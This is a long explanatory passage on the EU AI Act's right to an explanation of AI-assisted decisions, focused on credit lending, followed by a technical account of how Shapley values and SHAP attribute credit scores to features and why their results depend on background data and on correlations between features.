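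A list of attributions would fall well short of what BEUC's reading requires. "Income −5" does not show whether the provider validated the model or whether the officer had time to read the file. But BEUC's reading goes beyond the wording of Article 86, which requires an account of one decision and the system's role in it. A deployer that reveals how its staff used the score gives some evidence about human oversight. The provider usually holds the evidence about training data and validation, and an authority can obtain it more easily than a refused applicant can.

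Hospes and colleagues take a more graduated approach, borrowed from the German law professor Gerrit Hornung, in which the explanation must contain more when the likely harm is more serious. A refused mortgage would call for more detail than a refused instalment plan for a phone. But their list of components is long, and includes the effects of the decision on the individual and on society, as well as a rough description of how the algorithm works. The effects on society are hard to fit under "main elements of the decision taken", and a letter that covered everything on the list might no longer be clear.

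The Act sets no deadline or format for a deployer's answer. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which the deployer would reply free of charge, in plain language and normally within a month. BEUC also wants deployers to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons for refusing whenever they believe they don't owe one.

BEUC also called on the EU to issue guidelines on Article 86. The Commission's duty to issue guidelines covers Article 26, on deployers' obligations, but does not name Article 86. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of guidelines that the Commission planned for 2026, including one on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Those guidelines could address explanations, because the two sets of duties overlap. When Hospes and colleagues wrote in February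 2025, no court had interpreted Article 86, though the Court of Justice had received a first request to do so, in a case involving the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria.

### Explaining a model that someone else built

A lender that buys a scoring system must give the explanation, even though the provider knows far more about the model. Article 13 tries to close this gap by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 does not clearly require providers to build in an attribution tool or any other way of explaining individual cases.

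Parliament's version of the right expressly referred to the provider's transparency duties in Article 13, but the final text does not. Hospes and colleagues still regard the provider's transparency as a precondition, because a deployer that cannot interpret a system's output cannot explain a decision based on it.

If the provider supplies only a score, the lender could try to calculate attributions itself. But post-hoc methods usually have to run the model on many altered cases, and the lender's contract may set a fee for each query or forbid such use. The lender also needs background data, the reference cases that the method compares the applicant with, and only the provider might have them. Lenders would do better to settle these points before they buy the system.

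Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs it generates for at least six months. The logs might not contain everything needed to recalculate an attribution, so a lender that wants to explain old decisions should also store the applicant's data and the model version.

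Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Without this notice, an applicant may never know to ask for an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that this duty is wider than Article 86 because it applies even if the system only assisted and the decision had no serious effect. They think a deployer that stays silent should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system.

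Another complication is that one company may run the model while another makes the decision, as in the Austrian phone contract case. Hospes and colleagues think the customer can probably claim the explanation from the credit bureau that runs the model, which fits the SCHUFA judgment. But the bureau can explain only the score and does not know how the phone operator used it.

### What other EU law leaves for Article 86

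Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Compared with the GDPR, Article 86 therefore mainly adds decisions that a human made with the help of an AI system. According to AlgoSoc, it also covers systems that use no personal data, such as software that allocates work using anonymised location data. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can also supplement a partial right in another law. If that law gives a right to the reasons for a decision but not to an account of the AI system's role, the person could still claim that account under Article 86.

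In consumer credit, for example, Article 86 may add little, because Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes the right to a "clear and comprehensible" explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also express their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, through national laws such as Austria's new consumer credit act.

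The directive requires only that the assessment involve automated processing, so it covers cases where a loan officer makes the decision using an automated score. It therefore covers many of the cases that Article 86 would otherwise have added to those covered by the GDPR. Its "effects on the decision" are also close to the AI Act's "role of the AI system". The two laws still differ when a lender refuses for a reason unrelated to creditworthiness, such as a policy of not financing a certain product. The directive's explanation concerns the assessment, while Article 86 covers the main elements of the whole decision, as long as the decision is still based on the system's output.

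The directive also sets rules that consumers can check the explanation against. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use information from social networks or sensitive data such as health data. An attribution list that named such a feature would expose a breach, but a list of only the five largest contributions might leave the feature out.

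The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. The EU's older mortgage rules contain no comparable right to an explanation. An applicant is therefore among the people with the most to gain from Article 86 when a bank employee uses an AI score in refusing them a mortgage.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. An amending law that entered into force a few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The amended Article 113, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also keeps the general date. Going by Article 113 alone, the right has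 applied since 2 August 2026.

Other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use the right in Article 86. The postponed sections include Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that rule's new date, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A lender can argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right explicitly. But the postponed sections also contain Articles 13 and 26, so on the applicant's reading, deployers already owe explanations even though providers do not yet have to help them.

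Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act if their high-risk system came onto the market or into service before the new date of application, unless the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every credit model in use today meets the date condition. The Act's prohibitions still apply to exempt systems, but the exemption makes no exception for Article 86. Guidance from a Bavarian business association, vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also treats the transitional rule as covering both providers and deployers. The text therefore favours the lender, though an applicant could reasonably argue that the rule's purpose is to spare companies from redesigning finished products, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign.

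Law firms' summaries do not settle whether Article 86 already applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the general date stands and that the amendments postpone only individual obligations and certain categories of system, which would suggest that it does. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and Kowalski do not mention Article 86, but they say the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, which would suggest that it does not yet apply.

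The exemption will also continue after 2027. According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, it covers further copies of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that first came onto the market in 2027 and still owe no explanation under Article 86. Whether a retrained model keeps the exemption will depend on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender with an old, unchanged model has no such deadline, and the people it refuses will have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive or the GDPR.

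## How does a Shapley value divide a prediction among features?

A lender that explains a score with SHAP values uses a rule for sharing out money that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide what they earn together. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) notes that it has become a central concept of that theory, with applications in economics and politics. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

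### Shapley's rule

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Shapley's rule with a company whose profit, v(S), depends on the group S of employees who come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, the change in profit from each arrival depends on who is already there. For example, a driver adds nothing until someone has packed the van. The rule credits each employee with the average change they make across all possible orders of arrival.

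For player i in a group N of n players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what player i adds to that group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two players, each of the two orders counts for half.

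Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, here for a game in which an empty group earns nothing:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the total that they earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

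Because of efficiency, SHAP values add up to the difference between a person's score and the baseline. Additivity is useful for models that sum the results of many decision trees, because software can explain each tree separately and then add up the SHAP values.

### From players to features

A model's features can take the place of players, but the formula needs a value for every group of players, and a credit model usually needs all of its inputs to produce a score. The value function turns the model into a game by assigning a prediction to each group of known features, and the axioms hold only relative to that function. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. A feature that the model never uses can still receive a non-zero Shapley value if the value function gives it an effect.

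Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, filled in the unknown features with every possible combination of values, ran the model on each and averaged the outputs. They wanted to correct a flaw in earlier methods, which varied one feature at a time. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Varying either input alone doesn't change the output, so the earlier methods assigned no importance to either. The average output with both inputs unknown is 3/4 and the actual output is 1. Shapley's rule gives each input half of the difference, or 1/8.

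*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, by Lundberg and Lee, uses a different value function, the average prediction for cases that share the known feature values. This average is hard to calculate, so the paper approximates it by treating the features as independent and filling in the unknown ones with values drawn from the data regardless of the known ones. The definition leads to conditional Shapley values and the approximation to interventional ones, which can differ when features are correlated. The calculations below use the interventional version unless noted otherwise.

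Lundberg and Lee's solution is the only one that meets three conditions. The values add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME, with its usual settings, can violate the first or third condition.

Some evidence suggests that people find this division natural, at least when they can see the whole model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed 34 people a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from an average of 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, participants most often chose the equal split that SHAP produces.

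### A worked example

Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk of default, in percent, as

Risk = 10 + 20m + 10u + 20mu

Here m is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not, and u is 1 if she uses most of her available credit and 0 if not. The last term is an interaction that adds 20 points only if she has both problems. Our applicant has both, so her risk is 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 60.

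To compute attributions, the software compares the applicant with a reference person. It takes the known features from her and the unknown ones from the reference person, and runs the model on the mixture. The table shows the results for two reference people.

| Features taken from the applicant | Reference person with neither problem | Reference person with a missed payment only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 |
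| m | 30 | 30 |
| u | 20 | 60 |
| m and u | 60 | 60 |

The reference person has neither problem and a risk of 10. Adding m first raises the risk from 10 to 30, or 20 points. Adding m after u raises it from 20 to 60, or 40 points. The Shapley value of m is the average of these changes, 30 points. Adding u raises the risk by 10 points if u comes first and by 30 if it comes after m, so its Shapley value is 20 points. The two values add up to 50, the difference between the risk with both problems (60) and the reference person's risk (10).

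The missed payment thus gets its own 20 points plus half of the interaction, and heavy use of credit gets its own 10 points plus the other half. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) objects that SHAP values merge a feature's own effect with its interactions. An applicant who sees "missed payment +30" cannot tell that the missed payment would have counted for only 20 points if she had used less credit.

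When the reference person has also missed a payment, replacing that person's m with the applicant's changes nothing in either order, so m receives 0. Changing u raises the risk from 30 to 60, so u receives all 30 points. The feature that seemed most important now receives no points, even though the applicant, the model and her risk of 60 are the same as before.

Both results are correct. A Shapley value measures how a feature sets the applicant apart from the person she is compared with. Her missed payment gets a 0 when that person also missed a payment, which doesn't mean that the model ignored it. She can't interpret the number without knowing whom the lender compared her with.

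### Background data

In practice, lenders compare an applicant with many reference cases, which make up the background data. Her attributions are then the averages of the attributions from the single comparisons, as Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game*. Suppose the background contains ten people: six with neither problem, two with a missed payment only, one with heavy use only and one with both. Against the person with heavy use only, m receives 40 and u receives 0, and against the person with both problems, both features receive 0. The averages are

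m: (6 × 30 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 40 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 22

u: (6 × 20 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 18

The average risk in this group is 20, and 20 + 22 + 18 = 60. If the lender accepts only people with a risk below 25 and compares the applicant with the seven who qualify, m rises to about 31 and u falls to about 17.

Merrick and Taly found a similar effect with data from the loan platform Lending Club. They trained a model with five features and explained its rejection of a borrower whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. A comparison with all applicants gave the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio Shapley values of 0.00 each. A comparison with accepted applicants gave them values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together about a third of the total. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest value in both comparisons. A borrower who received only the comparison with all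 applicants would have concluded that three of the five features had played no part.

The background can also make a discriminatory model look almost neutral. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company whose model recommends every man and no woman. If 90% of the applicants in the background are men, a man who receives the top score of 1 gets an attribution of only 0.10 for being male, because most of the people he is compared with are also men. A rejected woman gets −0.90 for being female, which makes the discrimination obvious in her explanation.

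Averaging can also hide large effects. In a model of bicycle rentals that Merrick and Taly examined, the hour of the day had an average attribution close to zero because its positive and negative values cancelled out, yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The same could happen with an applicant's middling income, because the model may favour her over poorer people and penalise her relative to richer ones.

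Merrick and Taly think that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison. For a refused applicant, they recommend a comparison with accepted applicants, since comparing her with other refused applicants explains little about why she was refused. But lenders hold the data and run the software, so they choose, and a lender could pick a background that makes its model look better. Even an honest lender has no neutral background to use, because a background of zeros depends on how the data is coded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the same person's sex receives either 0 or −10, depending on which sex the developer recorded as 1.

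### Models that are plain weighted sums

In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features, each feature adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. That amount is the feature's interventional Shapley value, and it equals weight × (value − average), where the average is taken over the background data.

Suppose a model deducts 12 points for each missed payment, and the background average is 0.5 missed payments. For an applicant who has missed three, the Shapley value for missed payments is −12 × (3 − 0.5) = −30 points. She could check this figure with a calculator if the lender gave her the weight and the average.

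In a linear model, the background affects Shapley values only through its averages. If accepted applicants have missed 0.1 payments on average, the same three missed payments contribute −34.8. The formula also holds when features are correlated, because the interventional version doesn't take correlation into account. Conditional Shapley values require a more complicated formula, even for linear models.

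### How software computes the values

A model with n features has 2ⁿ groups of features, so each additional feature doubles the work. Ten features form 1,024 groups, and thirty form more than a billion. The software has to run the model for each group with every background case, so explaining one applicant with ten features and 100 background cases takes about 100,000 predictions.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided most of this work by sampling. Their program picks a random order of the features and a random reference case, records how the prediction changes when the feature in question is added, and repeats this many times. For predictions between 0 and 1, they calculated that about 65,000 draws per feature would bring 99% of attributions within 0.01 of the true value, even in the worst case. In their tests, about a thousand draws kept the error fairly small.

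KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the attributions at once. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the results of many altered cases. Each case stands for a group S of known features, and the program chooses the values φ that make φ₀ plus the attributions of the features in S come as close as possible to v(S). It weights each group by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

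where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups count most, because they show most clearly what a single feature does. With ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. If the program uses every group, the result is the exact Shapley value for the chosen background. With many features, it uses only a sample of the groups.

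Lundberg, Erion and Lee's TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling. A tree sends each case through a series of splits, such as "more than two missed payments?", until it reaches a leaf, an end point that contains a prediction. Only the features on the path to a leaf determine whether a case arrives there. TreeSHAP therefore moves down the tree, tracking what proportion of all feature groups would lead to each leaf, sorted by group size. The computing time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each added feature. The algorithm explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

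TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but only for its own value function, and it has two versions. The original, path-dependent version needs no separate background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Liu and colleagues prove that two trees with identical predictions for everyone can receive different path-dependent attributions if features are correlated. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also finds that these attributions can depend on how the developer built the model. They therefore partly describe the trees' internal layout, which does not affect any applicant's score.

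The interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this problem because it uses background data and depends only on the model's predictions. According to Liu and colleagues, however, the standard SHAP software uses at most 100 background cases for it. Version 0.47 of the software also changed the default way of handling unknown features in trees, according to the SHAP documentation. A lender that wants to reproduce an old explanation therefore also needs a record of the software version and settings.

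### Why repeated runs can disagree

Sampling causes errors in two places. The program may use only some of the feature groups, and the background is usually a small sample of all the people the lender could have used. Merrick and Taly suggest reporting the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the attributions in the N single comparisons:

average attribution ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √N

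Halving the error takes four times as many reference cases. In the bicycle model, 100 reference cases gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1, so the smaller sample had produced the wrong sign.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much this matters for lists of main reasons. They trained a neural network on German credit data and used the same software to explain the same high-confidence adverse prediction twice. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the other, they were savings, the status of the current account and credit history.

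This was an extreme case. Across the German data, the usual leading feature came first in 96–97% of runs. But on a larger set of credit records called Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. The program evaluated every group of the ten features, so the differences probably came from which 100 people each run used as background cases.

The attributions changed little by Hwang and colleagues' measure of distance, but several features had values so close that a small change was enough to reorder them. This may be a minor defect for an applicant who reads the full list of numbers. It is more serious if the lender sends only the top two or three reasons, because she may then receive a different explanation depending on the draw.

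*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that both the values and the rankings became more stable as the number of background cases grew, but computing them took longer. Another common remedy is to replace the data with a small set of typical cases computed by clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top features often differed substantially from those obtained with the full training data, because the typical cases are a different comparison group.

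A lender can also fix the random numbers the program uses, so that it repeats the same draw every time. This makes the explanation reproducible but not more accurate. Reproducibility would still help a data protection authority that wants to check a letter by recalculating the attributions. Unless the authority uses the same background cases and random numbers, it could find a different main reason even if the lender was honest.

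### Points, log-odds and the decision

The attributions in the risk example are in percentage points, but software often reports them in other units. The SHAP documentation lists log-odds as the raw output for yes-or-no predictions with XGBoost, a popular program for building tree models. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0 and one of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2.

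On this scale, the applicant's attributions compared with a person with neither problem are about 1.57 for the missed payment and 1.03 for heavy use, instead of 30 and 20. No fixed rate converts between the two scales. An attribution of 1 raises a 10% risk to about 23%, but a 50% risk to about 73%. The lender can set the software to explain probabilities instead, which most applicants would find easier to read.

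On either scale, the attributions explain the score and not the refusal. One can also apply Shapley's rule to the decision by setting the model's output to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, which can give very different results. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 25 or more, and compares the applicant with a person who has neither problem. A missed payment alone brings the risk to 30 and leads to a refusal, while heavy use alone brings it to 20 and does not. The missed payment therefore receives the whole attribution of 1 and heavy use receives 0, although heavy use accounts for 20 of the 50 points in the score.

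If the limit were 50, neither problem alone would lead to a refusal, and each feature would receive half of the attribution for the refusal. The attributions for the score would still be 30 and 20. An applicant who read them as the reasons for her refusal would be wrong about the role of heavy use at a limit of 25 and would underestimate it at a limit of 50.

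## Which Shapley value is right when features are correlated?

People with high incomes tend to have larger savings and to live in wealthier districts. When features are correlated like this, two correct calculations of the Shapley value can attribute the same score to different features. Shapley's axioms don't determine which calculation to use, because they apply only once someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that developers justify the Shapley value by citing the proof that it is unique, yet use several value functions that give very different results.

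### The competing versions

Let S be the group of known features, x_S the applicant's values for them, and X a person drawn at random. "Rest" stands for all the other features. The main value functions are:

- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). One reference person, b, supplies the missing values.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Many reference people supply the missing values, whether or not they resemble the applicant, and the software averages the results.
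- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average prediction for people who share the applicant's known values.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The "do" means that someone sets the known features to the applicant's values in the real world and the other features respond.

Asymmetric Shapley values differ in another way. They usually keep the conditional value function but no longer give every order of arrival the same weight:

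φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(i and all features before it) − v(all features before i)]

The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. A developer who knows that one feature causes another can instead give weight only to orders in which the cause comes first.

Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The two versions give the same values if the features are independent, but features in data about people rarely are.

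### An unused feature that gets almost half the blame

Suppose a lender's model is f = x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's income. The file also contains x₂, the wealth of her district, which the model does not use. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The applicant has −2 on both, far below average, so her score is −2.

In the interventional version, knowing her income gives a prediction of −2. Knowing only her district gives 0, because the software fills in incomes from the whole population. Income therefore changes the prediction by −2 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is −2 and the district's is 0.

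The conditional version uses her district to estimate her income. People from districts at −2 have an average income of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, so the prediction is −1.8 when only the district is known.

Income: ½ × (−2 − 0) + ½ × (−2 − (−1.8)) = −1.1

District: ½ × (−1.8 − 0) + ½ × (−2 − (−2)) = −0.9

The district gets almost half the blame although the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, which applies to v and not to f. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

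Conditional attributions can also have the wrong sign. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples works like a credit score that awards 100 points for a steady job and 1 point for a savings account. A third of applicants have both, a third have only the job and a third have only the account. An applicant with both receives −7.9 for her account, because account holders average 51 points while all applicants average 67. An applicant with a job but no account receives +16.1 for not having an account. These attributions suggest that opening an account lowers the score, although it always adds a point.

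The result also depends on which columns the lender includes in the explanation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the conditional values of all the others. If the lender's file listed district wealth twice under different names, income's conditional value would change from −1.1 to −0.8, and each copy would get −0.6. Income's interventional value would stay at −2, and both copies would get 0.

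### Combinations that hardly exist

The interventional version has a different problem. To calculate income's contribution, the software combines the applicant's very low income with other people's districts, half of which are wealthier than average. Under the assumed correlation, fewer than one in 50,000 people with her income live in such a district.

This does no harm if the model is f = x₁, but it matters if the model uses both features. Suppose the model is 4x₁ − 3x₂. The applicant still scores −2, but her interventional attributions are −8 for income and +6 for the district. These correctly reflect what the formula does with each input. For example, someone with her income in an average district would score −8. But almost no such people exist, and an applicant could easily conclude from −8 and +6 that her income had hurt her score badly and her poor district had helped it a lot. The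 conditional attributions are −1.7 for income and −0.3 for the district.

Other combinations are impossible rather than rare. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) found in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that, in census data, the method can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. Kumar and colleagues describe a model in which one feature is the product of two others. Lenders often have a similar feature, the ratio of debt to income. The interventional version would combine an applicant's debt and income with somebody else's ratio. The model's training data contains no cases in which these three figures contradict each other, so its prediction depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

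*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the possible values of two features are divided into a square grid and all the data lie in the cells along the diagonal. A person's interventional SHAP values then depend only on the model's output in the cells of the same row and column, and all but one of those cells are empty. A developer could therefore change the explanation by changing the output in the empty cells, without making the model less accurate. A company might do this on purpose, but training can also produce different outputs in those cells by chance.

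### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional version avoids these combinations, but the lender has to estimate which values are likely given the ones it knows. Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation with d features requires knowing 2^d distributions. Looking up similar people in the data doesn't work well either. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else shares any of the applicant's exact values, every feature receives the same attribution, whatever the model does. Treating nearly equal values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

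*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) develops four solutions. The first assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution. The second keeps each feature's actual distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features. The third gives more weight to training cases that resemble the applicant on the known features. The fourth uses the third method when few features are known and one of the first two otherwise.

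Aas and colleagues tested these methods on artificial data, for which they could calculate the conditional values very accurately. In an experiment with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for KernelSHAP, which ignores correlation, and 0.20 for the best combined method. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which is supposed to take some correlation into account, also had an error of 1.18. The tests show that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP approximate conditional values poorly, but they can't show that the conditional version is the right one, because Aas and colleagues used it as the standard of accuracy.

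The choice of Shapley value can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and sorted the features into twelve groups of related ones. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method was the one that lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

Aas and colleagues recommend reporting one total for each group of correlated features. In the income example, both versions would give income and district a joint value of −2. Grouping would spare the applicant a misleading split, though she would no longer learn that only her income counted. The two versions can still disagree after grouping, as they did for the mortgage customer.

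Newer methods make estimation easier. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the missing distributions with large models trained in advance on tables of data, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a statistical estimator. But even a perfect estimate would give the unused district −0.9.

### True to the model or true to the data

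Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the strongest defence of the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income may affect where people live, but changing the income field in the program doesn't change the district field. Explaining the program therefore means changing some inputs while the others vary as they usually do, which is the interventional calculation. It requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world, because the only causal relationship involved is that inputs determine the output.

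Janzing and colleagues therefore think Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat the interventional version as an approximation of the conditional one. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP as Aas and colleagues had done. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that SHAP's creators later came to favour the interventional version.

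This argument is convincing if we want to know how the program works. It doesn't answer the objection about impossible inputs, since we may learn little about how a program treats real people from its response to a person who cannot exist. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know about the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes choosing the Shapley value according to the purpose of the explanation, and supports this with two experiments.

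The first experiment used a model trained to predict defaults on loans from Lending Club. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were replaced, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when the replacements followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, and in such a model the interventional value of a feature is the amount by which the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that these values describe the model, but it doesn't show that real applicants could change their features one at a time.

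In the second experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out. This is useful to a researcher looking for candidates to test, but a refused applicant wants to know which features the lender's model used to reach its score.

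Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic. They call the choice a "catch-22" because one version requires extra modelling of the data and the other relies on unrealistic inputs, and they conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. This is a fair objection to using one number for every purpose, but it is weaker against a lender that asks a narrow question, says which version it uses and checks that its model behaves sensibly on the combinations of feature values the software creates.

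### Adding causes

Neither version distinguishes causation from correlation. In the income example, a poor district may limit people's job opportunities, people with low incomes may move to cheaper districts, or a third factor, such as parents' wealth, may affect both. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) shows that different causal structures can produce identical data but require different attributions. The table applies this analysis to the applicant, listing the attribution for income first and the one for district second.

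| Version | District affects income | Income affects district | A third factor affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −2 and 0 | −2 and 0 | −2 and 0 |
| Conditional | −1.1 and −0.9 | −1.1 and −0.9 | −1.1 and −0.9 |
| Causal | −1.1 and −0.9 | −2 and 0 | −2 and 0 |
| Asymmetric, known causes first | −0.2 and −1.8 | −2 and 0 | −1.1 and −0.9 |

The causal version gives the district a share only if moving people to a poorer district would lower their incomes. Heskes and colleagues split this share into a direct effect, which is zero here because the model ignores the district, and an indirect effect through income. They criticise the interventional version because it shows only direct effects and so misses root causes. They also criticise asymmetric values based on the conditional version, because these credit the district even when a third factor explains its correlation with income.

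Asymmetric values can assign nearly all the blame to the root cause. Frye and colleagues used them to explain a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value across the whole data set, but it had the largest value after they required age, sex, native country and race to come before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Its value rose because sex explains enough of the variation in marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours to be a strong predictor of income on its own.

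This power depends on the order someone chooses. Heskes and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally receives a Shapley value of 1/4. If the developer declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even if the first has no effect on the second.

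*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects that a root cause then receives the same attribution whatever happens further down the chain. If the district comes first, an applicant from a district at −2 gets −1.8 for it even if her income is average. Her score is exactly average, so her income gets +1.8 to offset this. The paper also criticizes causal Shapley values for setting a feature to a value without the circumstances that normally produce it. It proposes intervening on the links between features instead.

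Someone also has to supply the causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025), a software package for these methods, requires the user to state which features come first in the causal order and where hidden common causes exist. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal structure from the data, but several structures may fit equally well, so it estimates a set of possible effects. Data on income and district alone would not be enough to distinguish the columns of the table. A lender that publishes causal attributions is therefore making claims about society that an applicant may dispute and the lender may be unable to prove.

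### Which of my data did the lender use?

The interventional version is the best of the four for this question, because it always assigns zero to a feature that the model ignores. A lender that reported the conditional values would tell the applicant that her district lowered her score by 0.9 points, even though deleting the district from her file would not have changed the score. That is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that an explanation describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

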